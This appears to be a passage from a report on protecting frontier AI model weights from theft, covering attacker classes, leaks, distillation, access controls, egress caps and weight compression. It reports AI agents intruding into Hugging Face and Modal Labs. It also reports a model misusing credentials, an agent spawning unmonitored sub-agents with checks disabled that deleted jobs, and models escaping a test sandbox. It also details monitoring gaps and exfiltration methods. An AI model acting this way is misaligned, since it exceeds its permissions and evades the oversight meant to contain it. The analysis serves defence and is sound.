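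RAND stresses that strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another. Better encryption on the main copy of the weights doesn't protect a checkpoint that somebody forgot to delete, and a locked server room won't stop a bribed engineer.

Bribery may also be easier than it sounds. A recruiter can hide that they work for a foreign government and invent a cause that appeals to the target. For instance, they might pose as a campaigner for openness when approaching an employee who thinks AI companies are too secretive.

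### Five classes of attacker, five security levels

RAND sorts attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them. Each has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, that describes the protection needed to stop it.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Resources for one attack, at most | Vectors likely to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateur attempts | one person with limited skills, several days, $1,000 | 0 of 38 |
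| SL2 | opportunistic attempts by professionals | one capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | 2 |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates and insiders | ten professionals, several months, $1 million, or one insider with less money but good access | 13 |
| SL4 | standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | 18 |
| SL5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | 29 |

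The last column shows how many vectors RAND judged more than 60% likely to succeed against an ordinary technology company with only SL1 defences. It is not an estimate of how vulnerable any AI developer is today.

The number of likely vectors rises from 2 at SL2 to 13 at SL3. SL3 covers both criminal gangs and the developer's own staff, because RAND judged that they cost about the same to defend against. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, so a company could meet it in full and still lose its weights to an unhappy researcher. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

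State agencies have larger budgets than criminals and different kinds of capabilities, such as intercepting communications, giving their agents legal cover, and placing trained people in jobs years before they are needed. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 SL4-class operations a year, but only a handful of SL5-class operations.

The levels are defined by which attackers a system can stop, whatever equipment it uses. A system is at SL3, for example, if it can "likely thwart" the attackers in that row. RAND also suggests measures for each level but says they are not a complete standard, so adopting all of them doesn't prove that a company has reached the level. SL5 is defined more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most attacks of that class. In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable.

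### How far the estimates rest on judgement

The feasibility scores are largely informed opinion. RAND interviewed 32 experts (31, according to the report's conclusion), including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, six government security specialists and six prominent people from the security industry. It arrived at the scores in several steps:

1. RAND compiled possible attacks from published sources and the experts' suggestions. It kept those with a documented real case, along with some that most of the experts who commented thought likely, or that several experts said had happened in secret.
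2. The experts scored each vector for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%.
3. RAND showed them the provisional scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops where they could argue in person.
4. It settled on a score near the centre of the opinions, leaving out any that known cases contradicted.

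Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, so some scores may reflect just a few people's views. The final scores aren't mathematical averages, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of single numbers.

Here are some of the results:

| Vector | Amateurs | Lone professionals | Syndicates and insiders | State, standard | State, top priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
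| Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribery | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing an agent as an employee | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reading leaked signals, such as power use | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover of the building | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A score covers one step of an attack. Tricking an employee counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several other defences remain, so a 5 doesn't mean an 80% chance of stealing a model. But the score is for a single operation, and attackers can try again. Ten independent attempts, each with a 20% chance of success, would have an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Real attempts on the same company aren't independent, since a failed one may alert the defenders.

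The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. They disagreed more about physical attacks, spies and what states can do, which are the hardest subjects to study from public evidence. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The scores for SL3 and below are therefore more reliable than those for SL4 and SL5. All the scores date from 2024, before AI systems could do much hacking by themselves.

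### Weights that leaked after limited sharing

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models whose weights it would give to researchers who applied. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and Meta had no way to recall the copies. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, or about 130 GB at 2 bytes each. That July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

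In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model and that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Although the leaked copy was quantized, it attracted attention for its quality.

According to RAND, at least one of these leaks, and perhaps both, involved a model that was among the best available. In both cases the developer had given the files to outsiders and one of them passed the files on, so nobody had to break into the developer's systems.

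### Trade secrets without weights

The best-documented theft from a frontier developer is the case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to US prosecutors, Ding copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account, starting in May 2022, while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer, but didn't include any model weights.

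Google began investigating Ding in December 2023, more than a year and a half after the copying started. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison.

Ding's case shows that an insider at a large, security-conscious company can take valuable files for a long time without being caught. It is weaker evidence about weight theft, because documents are much smaller than weights and many more employees have a reason to open them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) treats technical know-how as a separate problem, with 44 attack vectors and its own five levels, and notes that a short conversation can reveal some of it.

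### Intrusions that reached something else

In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work and took details about the design of the company's technology. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told staff and the board in April 2023. They didn't tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual and that no customer data had been taken.

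Bengio and colleagues also mention an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. In 2026 a supply-chain attack reached two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers took intellectual property, according to Developments Today's *OpenAI says TanStack attack reached two employee devices*. The breach at Mercor that year exposed a supplier's data, and no one has reported that it included weights.

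In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) initially listed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials as affected. OpenAI disclosed its models' involvement five days later. Drawing on later findings, Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) gives a fuller list: five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database, computing clusters and some code repositories. Fortune (2026) reported that Modal Labs, another technology company, said OpenAI's agent had reached it too.

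Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site and no unauthorised changes in the software it had released. The customer datasets seemed to relate to AI benchmarks, so the agents don't appear to have been looking for weights, and most weights on Hugging Face are public anyway.

The incident also exposes a weakness in RAND's scale, which measures attackers by the number of skilled people they employ. Hugging Face said an AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion, and the company recovered records of about 17,600 of the agents' actions over five days. If AI can do the work of professional hackers, a small group with a few thousand dollars may be able to attempt attacks that RAND expected only from a syndicate. Defenders can use AI too, as Hugging Face did to detect and analyse the break-in.

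### What the lack of public cases can show

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. None appears to have become public in the year since.

In April 2025 Gladstone AI, a company that has advised the US government on AI risks, reported that attackers had stolen intellectual property from an AI data centre belonging to a leading US technology company. Gladstone said it learned of this while talking to national security officials and data centre operators. It didn't name the company or say what was stolen, which could have been weights, chip designs or something else. Without a second source, the claim doesn't confirm a theft of weights, but it is a reason not to assume that the public record is complete.

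There are other reasons to think cases may be missing. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. A company that does notice may keep quiet, as OpenAI did about the forum breach for more than a year. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of attacks by highly resourced states that they knew of had never become public.

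The lack of public reports of stolen weights is weaker evidence against theft by a state than against theft by criminals or activists. A state would want to keep the theft secret. Criminals would be more likely to sell the weights or demand a ransom, and activists might publish them, as the person who posted LLaMA did.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that a given group has stolen a frontier model. If the public would hear of such a theft 90% of the time, hearing nothing should reduce that estimate to about 4%:

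(0.3 × 0.1) ÷ (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 0.04

If the public would learn of a theft only 20% of the time, as might be true when a state is the thief, the estimate falls only to about 26%. The lack of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence that no criminal group has stolen and released a leading closed model, but poor evidence that no intelligence agency has stolen one.

US developers accuse several Chinese AI companies of sending huge numbers of questions to American models to imitate them. A company that already had the weights could generate the answers on its own machines, without paying for them or risking discovery. This suggests that those companies didn't have the weights of the models they were questioning, though a Chinese intelligence agency could have them and not share them.

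### Imitating a model through its answers

The imitation that US developers complain about is called distillation. A developer collects a teacher model's answers to a large number of questions and trains a student model to give similar answers. Developers often use this standard technique to make smaller versions of their own models, but using it to copy a competitor's leading model without permission breaks the main US companies' terms of service, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

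In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, that would be 32 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of a 30-trillion-token training corpus. Data on this scale could teach useful skills, such as planning a coding task, but only to a model that is already capable. The model's developer still has to pay for pre-training, which a thief with the weights would avoid.

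Politicians often describe distillation as theft. A US House bill introduced in April 2026 was called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, although it was about querying models and copying their answers. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress in AI relies on capabilities extracted from American models. That may be true of some skills, but it is hard to measure from outside, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have also published a good deal of engineering work of their own.

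Part of the confusion is that several different acts get called "stealing a model":

| Act | What the attacker gets | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights | an exact copy | almost nothing |
| Extraction | some of the real weights, calculated from the model's answers | limit the details that answers reveal |
| Distillation | a different model with some of the same skills | close the accounts, but not take back the answers |
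| Stealing an account | use of the model on the developer's servers | cancel the login |

Extraction means reconstructing a model's weights from its answers. Each answer contains a little information about the weights that produced it, so in theory enough answers could reveal them all. Researchers have recovered one layer of several OpenAI models in this way. RAND's experts rated going further anywhere from very easy to obviously infeasible.

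The trade in stolen accounts is growing. According to LB.ua, Google's researchers found sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, and some promise a free replacement if the developer blocks the account. Buyers still depend on the developer's servers and have to get past its safeguards.

RAND includes both extraction and distillation among its 38 attack vectors because it considered mimicking a model as well as copying it. It gave distillation only a 40–60% chance of success, even for a top-priority state operation. That estimate looks too low if success means picking up some of a model's skills, which ordinary companies now seem able to do, but it may still be about right for reproducing a whole frontier model. Guarding the weights files does not prevent distillation, since the attacker needs only the model's answers, which the developer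 sells.

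## How do developers control access to weights?

Developers put several checks between their staff and the weights, so a thief who gets past one still has to get past the rest. The fullest public account is in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which lists ten controls. The list doesn't give an order, but a request from an engineer who needs to open a weights file would typically go like this:

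1. The engineer's laptop proves that it is an approved company device.
2. The engineer logs in with a hardware key.
3. The system checks that the engineer's role allows access to the file.
4. A second employee approves the request.
5. The storage service checks that the request comes from a permitted network.
6. The access expires after a short time.
7. A central system keeps a record of what happened.

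### The laptop and the login

At Anthropic, only approved devices that the company manages can log in to systems containing weights, so a criminal who buys an engineer's password can't use it from another computer. An attacker could still try to take over the engineer's laptop, so Anthropic also uses a software allowlist, which lets employees' devices run only programs that the company has approved. This blocks even malware that nobody has seen before, which traditional antivirus software can miss because it works by trying to recognise bad programs.

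Attackers can still exploit a flaw in an approved program. An allowlist that approves Python normally also lets it run any script, including code from packages that criminals have tampered with, as they did with LiteLLM. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the first version of many of these controls, says only that the allowlist and the company's detection software block "less sophisticated malware".

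The hardware key is a small device that the engineer plugs in or holds near the laptop. When the engineer registers it with a website, the key creates a pair of matching codes. It keeps the private one and gives the website the public one. Each login then has four steps:

1. The website sends a random number.
2. The browser passes the number to the key, along with the address of the page that the engineer is actually on.
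3. The engineer touches the key, which signs the number and the address with the private code for that address.
4. The website checks the signature with the public code.

Suppose a thief copies the login page to a slightly different address and the engineer is fooled. If the company used six-digit codes sent by text message, the engineer would type the code into the fake page and the thief could enter it on the real one seconds later. A hardware key prevents this even if the engineer notices nothing wrong. The browser gives the key the fake address, and the key has no private code for that address, so it can't produce a signature that the real website would accept.

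Hardware keys work well against phishing in practice. In 2022, criminals sent staff at the internet company Cloudflare to a fake login page, and three employees entered their passwords. The criminals still couldn't log in, because Cloudflare required hardware keys. A very similar attack succeeded at Twilio, another technology company, at about the same time.

After a login, though, the website gives the browser a session token, a code that the browser sends with every later request so that the engineer doesn't have to log in each time. An attacker who uses malware to copy the token can get into the account without the key. An impostor might also persuade the company's help desk to register a new key.

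### The role and the second person

RAND's 2026 AI security guide recommends limiting access to weights by role, which is the set of permissions that goes with a job, so that capturing a recruiter's account, for example, does not give an intruder access to them. This protection tends to weaken over time because people change teams and keep their old permissions. An intruder may also find a way to give a minor account more permissions, which Anthropic counts among the six main kinds of attack it plans for.

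Under Anthropic's two-party authorization, even an engineer with the right role can't open the weights alone. The engineer confirms the request with a physical key and gives a reason, and a second person has to approve it at the time. The permission then expires automatically. A thief with one stolen account, or one disloyal engineer, would have to fool or recruit somebody else to get the file through this system.

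How much this helps depends on how many people have access. Suppose that each account has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others, and that any two accounts are enough to make and approve a request:

| People with access | Chance that at least one account is compromised | Chance that at least two are |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.4% |

Requiring a second account cuts the risk by a little more than half when 100 people have access, and by about 95% when 10 people do. The real benefit is smaller because compromises aren't independent. For example, one piece of malware could infect a whole team. Still, it makes sense that RAND (2024) advised developers to start by reducing the number of people with access and keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, neither of which was common practice at the time.

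Approvers can also stop paying attention. Anthropic has seen this with a similar check on Claude Code, its coding tool, which usually needs an employee's permission to run a command outside a pre-approved list. Almost all the commands are harmless, so employees have become less careful. Anthropic thinks even a simple attempt to make a bad command look relevant might get past them. Requests to read weights are presumably much rarer, which should help, but they come from colleagues, whom people tend to trust.

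### Using the access

The engineer's program now sends the storage service a request with a valid token. Cloud services often accept a token from anyone who presents it, so criminals collect tokens in bulk. In 2026, according to CyberScoop, affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group dumped 2,100 cloud access tokens from 40 corporate customers in 34 hours.

Anthropic's systems also check where the request comes from. If a thief uses a stolen but valid token from a rented server, the service refuses the request because the server's network address isn't on the approved list. Faking an approved address wouldn't work either, because the service would send its reply, including any weights, to that address, not to the thief. The check doesn't stop someone who is already inside an approved network, for example by controlling the engineer's laptop while it is connected. It also protects only the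 files for which it is turned on.

Anthropic makes privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour. A token stolen at a random moment would therefore work for another 30 minutes on average, whereas the link that exposed 38 TB of Microsoft's data was valid for decades. Short sessions help most against thieves who buy or find tokens later. Someone ready to act inside a data centre could copy the weights in far less than an hour, and malware on the laptop could wait for the next login.

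Finally, the central system records the access, and software checks for unusual patterns. Anthropic also uses honeypots, decoys that no honest employee has a reason to open, so any attempt to open one raises an alarm. Detection can still be slow, as in Linwei Ding's case at Google, and an insider whose job involves opening weights may not look unusual.

Three of the ten controls restrict where data can go, whoever asked for it:

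- Network segmentation separates systems of different sensitivity, so an intruder who breaks into a minor one can't easily reach the weights.
- Cloud storage restrictions block attempts to save weights outside approved locations.
- Egress limits cap how fast data can leave.

The approval steps are designed for people, but most reads of the weights come from inference servers, which load the files automatically without anyone approving each load. An intruder may therefore find it easier to impersonate a server than an engineer. Staff at a cloud company can also reach the weights without going through the developer's login system. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent protections, including approval controls for model deployments.

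### What Anthropic changed in 2026

In early April 2026 Anthropic's security team decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. It gave three reasons: Claude Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, staff were using far more AI agents, and the company was adding infrastructure quickly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes the programme that followed. Three of the changes are especially relevant to weights:

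- Fewer people and programs have standing access, meaning permission that is always switched on. If an account has no standing access, a thief who captures it still has to get a request approved.
- Computing clusters block all outgoing traffic by default. A program can contact an outside address only if someone has allowed it, so stolen data has fewer ways out.
- Internal services have to verify each other's identity before they communicate. An intruder on one machine can no longer pose as an inference server just by being on the same network. An intruder who controls a real inference server still has its identity.

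Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer. If all 150 engineers had spent three months on this, the total would have been about 37 person-years. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts lost standing access or how many still have it, so outsiders can't judge how much it reduced that access.

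Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists the same ten controls as the February one, according to ai.rud.is. The main visible difference is that Anthropic has redacted caveats on six of them, without identifying which six. In February the only redacted note in the list was about two-party authorization. The extra redactions could mean that the controls have more exceptions, or just that Anthropic has become more careful about describing them. In 2025 the company said it was working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses", so some existed at the start.

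The August report covers events up to mid-July, including most of the spring programme, but its list of controls didn't change. Such a list is evidently too general to show whether security has improved or worsened. For example, two companies could both have two-party authorization even if ten people can open the weights at one and a thousand can at the other.

The August report also explains why Anthropic expects weights to become harder to protect. New computing capacity comes from suppliers whose security varies, and attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences. Theft also becomes relatively more attractive as stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make it harder to misuse or copy a model without stealing it.

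### What other developers publish

OpenAI described a similar system in a June 2024 blog post. Staff requested access through an internal service called AccessManager, and access to storage containing weights required approval from more than one person. Permissions for sensitive files expired unless someone renewed them. OpenAI's research systems also blocked outgoing traffic by default, nearly two years before Anthropic's spring programme. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had added fingerprint checks in some areas and was limiting sensitive projects to selected staff.

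The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, was the most specific about access. It set out increasingly strict levels. At one level, people outside the core research team couldn't open a model's weights on their own authority. At a higher level, staff could reach models only from hardened workstations with extra logging. These levels were plans for more dangerous models and didn't describe what Google already had in place. The 2025 versions refer to RAND's security levels, which are defined by the attackers they should stop, so those versions give less detail about the checks an engineer would face.

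Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, is less specific. If Meta judged a model too dangerous to release, it would limit access to the core research team or a small number of experts and add protections against hacking. The framework doesn't describe how those people would log in or who would approve their access.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares several developers' policies. In every one, the developer commits to protecting weights against more sophisticated attackers as its models become more dangerous. These commitments are about results, so they don't reveal which checks a company uses. OpenAI's 2024 post is more useful for learning about these checks, but it is two and a half years old, and OpenAI may have changed much of the system since.

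### Agents don't fit rules written for people

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by using tools, such as a command line or a web browser. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic makes heavy internal use of two of its strongest models, Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, for coding and other agent work. An agent that works on an engineer's behalf can weaken most of the checks:

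- It can't touch a hardware key, so it uses a session that the engineer has opened or a stored credential of its own. Thieves can steal either.
- It often has all of the engineer's permissions, even if the task needs only a few.
- It runs on an approved machine in an approved network, so the device and location checks tell the system nothing about whether the request is legitimate.
- It may work for many hours, which gives engineers a reason to avoid hourly logins by using a longer-lasting credential.
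- It does far more than anyone can read in a log.

An attacker may be able to use the engineer's access without stealing anything. If the agent reads a web page or file with hidden instructions, it may follow them. The agent can also misuse its access without an attacker. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6, on very rare occasions, used login credentials in ways the user hadn't intended.

Anthropic uses models to monitor its agents, but people can check only a small part of what those models flag. In February, one monitoring model produced about 10,000 alerts a week. Other models filtered and summarised the alerts, and a researcher reviewed the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. By August the company reviewed about 50 cases a week by hand, according to ai.rud.is, but one of its two monitors checked only 0.2% of some internal traffic. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the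 monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

One incident in the August report shows how an agent can escape this monitoring. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused it to start more agents with their permission checks turned off. Nobody was monitoring these agents, and Anthropic found out about them only because one deleted many computing jobs. The company thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. The incident wasn't an attempt to take weights, but similar agents that copied files without deleting anything might not be noticed.

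Network restrictions can fail too. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had reached real computer systems from an outside company's test environment. The models had been told they had no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake. Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. Its own test environments now have software that blocks escape attempts as they happen and alerts a person. It has also extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its strongest agents.

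Anthropic now treats escape by its own models, which might hack their way out of its systems, as a security risk alongside theft by outsiders. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was not convinced that the company could reliably stop a future model from copying itself out. Members of the US Congress have asked Anthropic which internal systems a compromised model could reach, and a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar lists this among the questions the company hadn't fully answered.

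A sensible first step would be to give each agent its own identity, limit its access to what its task needs, and require a person's approval before it can reach weights. This is harder for agents that help train models, because the training software has to read and write weights constantly.

### RAND's plan for SL3

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, is a blueprint for the security level meant to stop organised criminals and insiders. It sets out 262 controls against 31 attack vectors, which RAND designed for developers to introduce gradually over six to twelve months. That is five to ten controls a week, though a large developer would already have many of them.

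RAND adapted the controls from NIST SP 800-53, the US government's standard catalogue of security measures. Many companies that sell cloud services to federal agencies already have to follow parts of it, so their engineers and auditors know how to apply it. The catalogue sorts its measures into 20 families, and several of these cover the same ground as Anthropic's list:

| NIST family | Example of a measure | Anthropic's version |
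|---|---|---|
| Access control | two people must approve certain actions | two-party authorization |
| Identification and authentication | people and devices must prove their identity | hardware keys and approved devices |
| Configuration management | computers run only authorised software | software allowlist |
| System and communications protection | networks block traffic that no rule permits | network segmentation |
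| Audit and accountability | staff review logs for unusual activity | central monitoring |

RAND describes the 31 attack vectors as highly feasible. In its 2024 report, RAND estimated that criminal syndicates and insiders were likely to succeed with only 13 of 38 vectors against a company with basic defences. RAND may now be using a lower threshold or a different list, or it may think that attackers have become more capable.

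The number of controls is a poor measure of security. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had added more than 100 controls to meet its own standard, but one company's control may correspond to several of NIST's. The main advantage of a shared list is that an auditor could check two developers against the same items, which the descriptions they publish now don't allow.

The timetable may be optimistic. In 2024, RAND thought developers could put its first priorities in place within a year. More than two years later, security assessments still place OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). RAND probably based its new timetable on a company that makes security a priority, as Anthropic did for a few months in 2026.

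### What the checks cost researchers

Stricter access could slow down AI development, as Free Press Journal notes. Suppose 100 researchers each make one request a day and wait ten minutes for approval. Together they would lose nearly 17 hours a day, about the working hours of two full-time employees. The loss might be greater, because refocusing after an interruption can take longer than the wait itself, and a researcher whose approver is asleep may lose the whole evening.

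Developers can avoid much of this burden by reducing the need for requests. Most employees who use an unreleased model need only its answers, which they can get through an internal service without opening the weights. Those who need the files include engineers who train or convert models and researchers who study how the weights work. For them, one approval could cover a specific task for a limited time. Two-party authorization is least burdensome and gives the most protection when few people need access to the files.

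Anthropic has also used Claude to help review routine code changes. It said in 2025 that its stricter rules for changing code hadn't significantly slowed its engineers, but it was judging its own system, which it had just introduced. The spring 2026 programme, which took priority over research where necessary, clearly took time from other work.

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks AI companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to". One reason companies hold back is that a company that slows its own researchers risks falling behind competitors that don't. A requirement would address this, but it would do less to reassure companies worried about foreign developers, who wouldn't have to follow the same rules.

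## Can limits on outgoing data stop theft?

A cap on outgoing data, or egress limit, can lengthen a theft from hours to months, but only at a site that doesn't need to send out much. This works because weights are far larger than answers. A 500-word answer is about 3 KB, and the 2 TB of weights in this report's example are as large as nearly 700 million such answers. A site that serves only text can therefore manage with a fairly slow connection, and an intruder who controls its servers has to send the weights over that same connection.

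Greenblatt (2024) worked through the idea in detail in *preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Much of the appeal of a cap is its simplicity. A small separate device can count outgoing bytes and cut the connection when the total gets too high, even if the attacker controls every GPU server behind it.

The device has to count the total data sent, because limits on individual transfers are easy to get around. MITRE's *Data Transfer Size Limits*, an entry in a public catalogue of hacking methods, lists groups that split stolen files into pieces. One of them, LuminousMoth, did this to get past a 5 MB limit.

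### How long would a theft take?

The basic formula is:

Time = file size ÷ permitted rate ÷ compression factor

The example's 2 TB is 16 trillion bits. At 10 megabits per second (Mbit/s), sending it takes 1.6 million seconds, or 18.5 days. If the thief can first compress the weights 16-fold, sending them takes just over a day.

A slower theft also gives the developer more time to notice it. If the chance of discovery is p each day, a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. The table uses a 1% daily chance, chosen for illustration.

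| Permitted rate | Time for 2 TB | Chance of success | Time if compressed 16-fold | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | over 99% | 17 minutes | over 99% |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 83% | 28 hours | 99% |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 16% | 11.6 days | 89% |

Even the strictest cap here does little to stop the theft of compressed weights unless the developer is also good at detecting intruders. If the developer has a 10% chance of discovering the thief each day, the 11.6-day theft would succeed about 30% of the time. Assuming a fixed daily chance is a simplification, because a thief who uses more of the connection is probably easier to notice.

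### How low can the cap go?

The cap can't be lower than what customers need. At 1 Mbit/s, a site can send 10.8 GB a day, or 3.6 million answers of 3 KB each. That would be plenty for a model that only a developer's staff use, but not for a popular product. *Text compression can be used to help secure model weights* (Rinberg, 2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is also about 1 TB, so a cap alone would delay a thief by about a day, or two days for the example model.

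These are rough guesses. If ten sites shared the traffic, each could have a cap ten times lower, but a commenter on Rinberg's post estimates that each data centre currently sends out 1 to 10 TB a day.

A thief who used the whole connection would leave customers without answers, and somebody would quickly notice. A careful thief would use a small share of it and need longer. The cap is mainly useful against a thief who doesn't mind being noticed and hopes to finish before anyone can react. Anthropic, which called its egress controls "preliminary" in 2025, hopes to lower the limits enough to detect a theft before it is complete.

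In 2024 Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply ensure that nobody could steal the weights without breaching the building's physical security. He gave a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful extra defence. He expected a developer's best model to generate roughly as many tokens as it had parameters, because a developer with much more demand than that would do better to train a larger model. He later added that the trend towards smaller models made the idea somewhat less compelling. However, models now do much of their work in reasoning text, which doesn't have to leave the building, and this counts in the idea's favour.

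### Compressing the answers

Developers can lower the cap further by compressing the answers before they leave. Language models predict text well, so if each side of the capped connection has a copy of a small model, the sender can transmit only what that model wouldn't have predicted. The outside copy is easier to steal, so the developer should use a model whose theft it could tolerate.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, reduced chatbot answers to about 9% of their original size this way, without losing a word. They reduced mathematics answers to about 3% by first asking the model to rewrite them as briefly as possible. The next table applies these ratios to a provider that sends 1 TB of text a day and sets its cap at exactly what it needs.

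| Answers leave as | Cap per day | Time to steal 2 TB | Time if the thief compresses 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary text | 1 TB | 2 days | 3 hours |
| compressed text | 90 GB | 22 days | 33 hours |
| short rewrites, compressed | 30 GB | 67 days | 4 days |

A thief who can compress the weights 16-fold cancels out most of the benefit of a cap on outgoing data. In practice, the cap would also have to allow for busy periods, which would help the thief further.

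Rinberg and colleagues tried a more extreme version in which a small model outside the cap drafts an answer and asks the large model yes-or-no questions about it. The large model sends back only its replies, which take up one bit each. With ten replies, the small model solved 23–72% of the easier problems that it had got wrong but a larger model had got right, and 7–38% of the harder ones. On the easier tests, it did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so most of the improvement there came from checking its work. Rinberg says the method isn't reliable enough to use in a product.

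### How far can a thief compress the weights?

Ordinary quantization has to leave a model that runs quickly. A thief can compress the weights much further, because they can unpack the file after the theft and retrain the model to repair the damage. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two small open-weight models from Alibaba. The scores are percentages on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gets about 25.

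| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | none | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | none | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per weight. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is about 14-fold. The retraining used 1 billion tokens, about 0.014% as many as the original training. Retraining alone can't have supplied the knowledge, since a model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same treatment.

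The larger model lost 22 points at 1.5 bits. It was retrained on only 50 million tokens, which may explain much of the difference. At its two milder settings, an existing compression method did about as well, so the new method mainly helps a thief who needs a very small file.

MMLU scores may also understate the damage. On ordinary web text, the smaller model's loss rose from 3.28 to 3.69 at 1.15 bits. By the formula at the start of this report, the probability it typically gave to the correct next token fell from about 3.8% to 2.5%. Performance might drop more on long coding tasks, where one mistake can spoil the rest of the work, than on multiple-choice questions.

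Brown and colleagues also extrapolate that compression of 100-fold or more may be possible. They compressed Llama 3 70B to 0.1 bits per weight, a 160-fold reduction, and found that the unpacked numbers were still close to the originals, but they didn't run full tests of whether the unpacked model still worked well. Across several model families, larger models seemed easier to compress, again judged by how close the numbers stayed to the originals. If test scores confirmed this, frontier models would be easier to steal than their size suggests.

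A developer can't assume that its 2 TB file will stay that size. Many models already run at 4 bits per weight, which would reduce the example file to 0.5 TB. Compressing 16-bit weights 16-fold means reducing them to 1 bit each. This now looks feasible with a modest loss of quality for models of around 1.5 billion parameters, but the published tests don't show whether the same is true for a trillion-parameter model.

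### Images, voice and video

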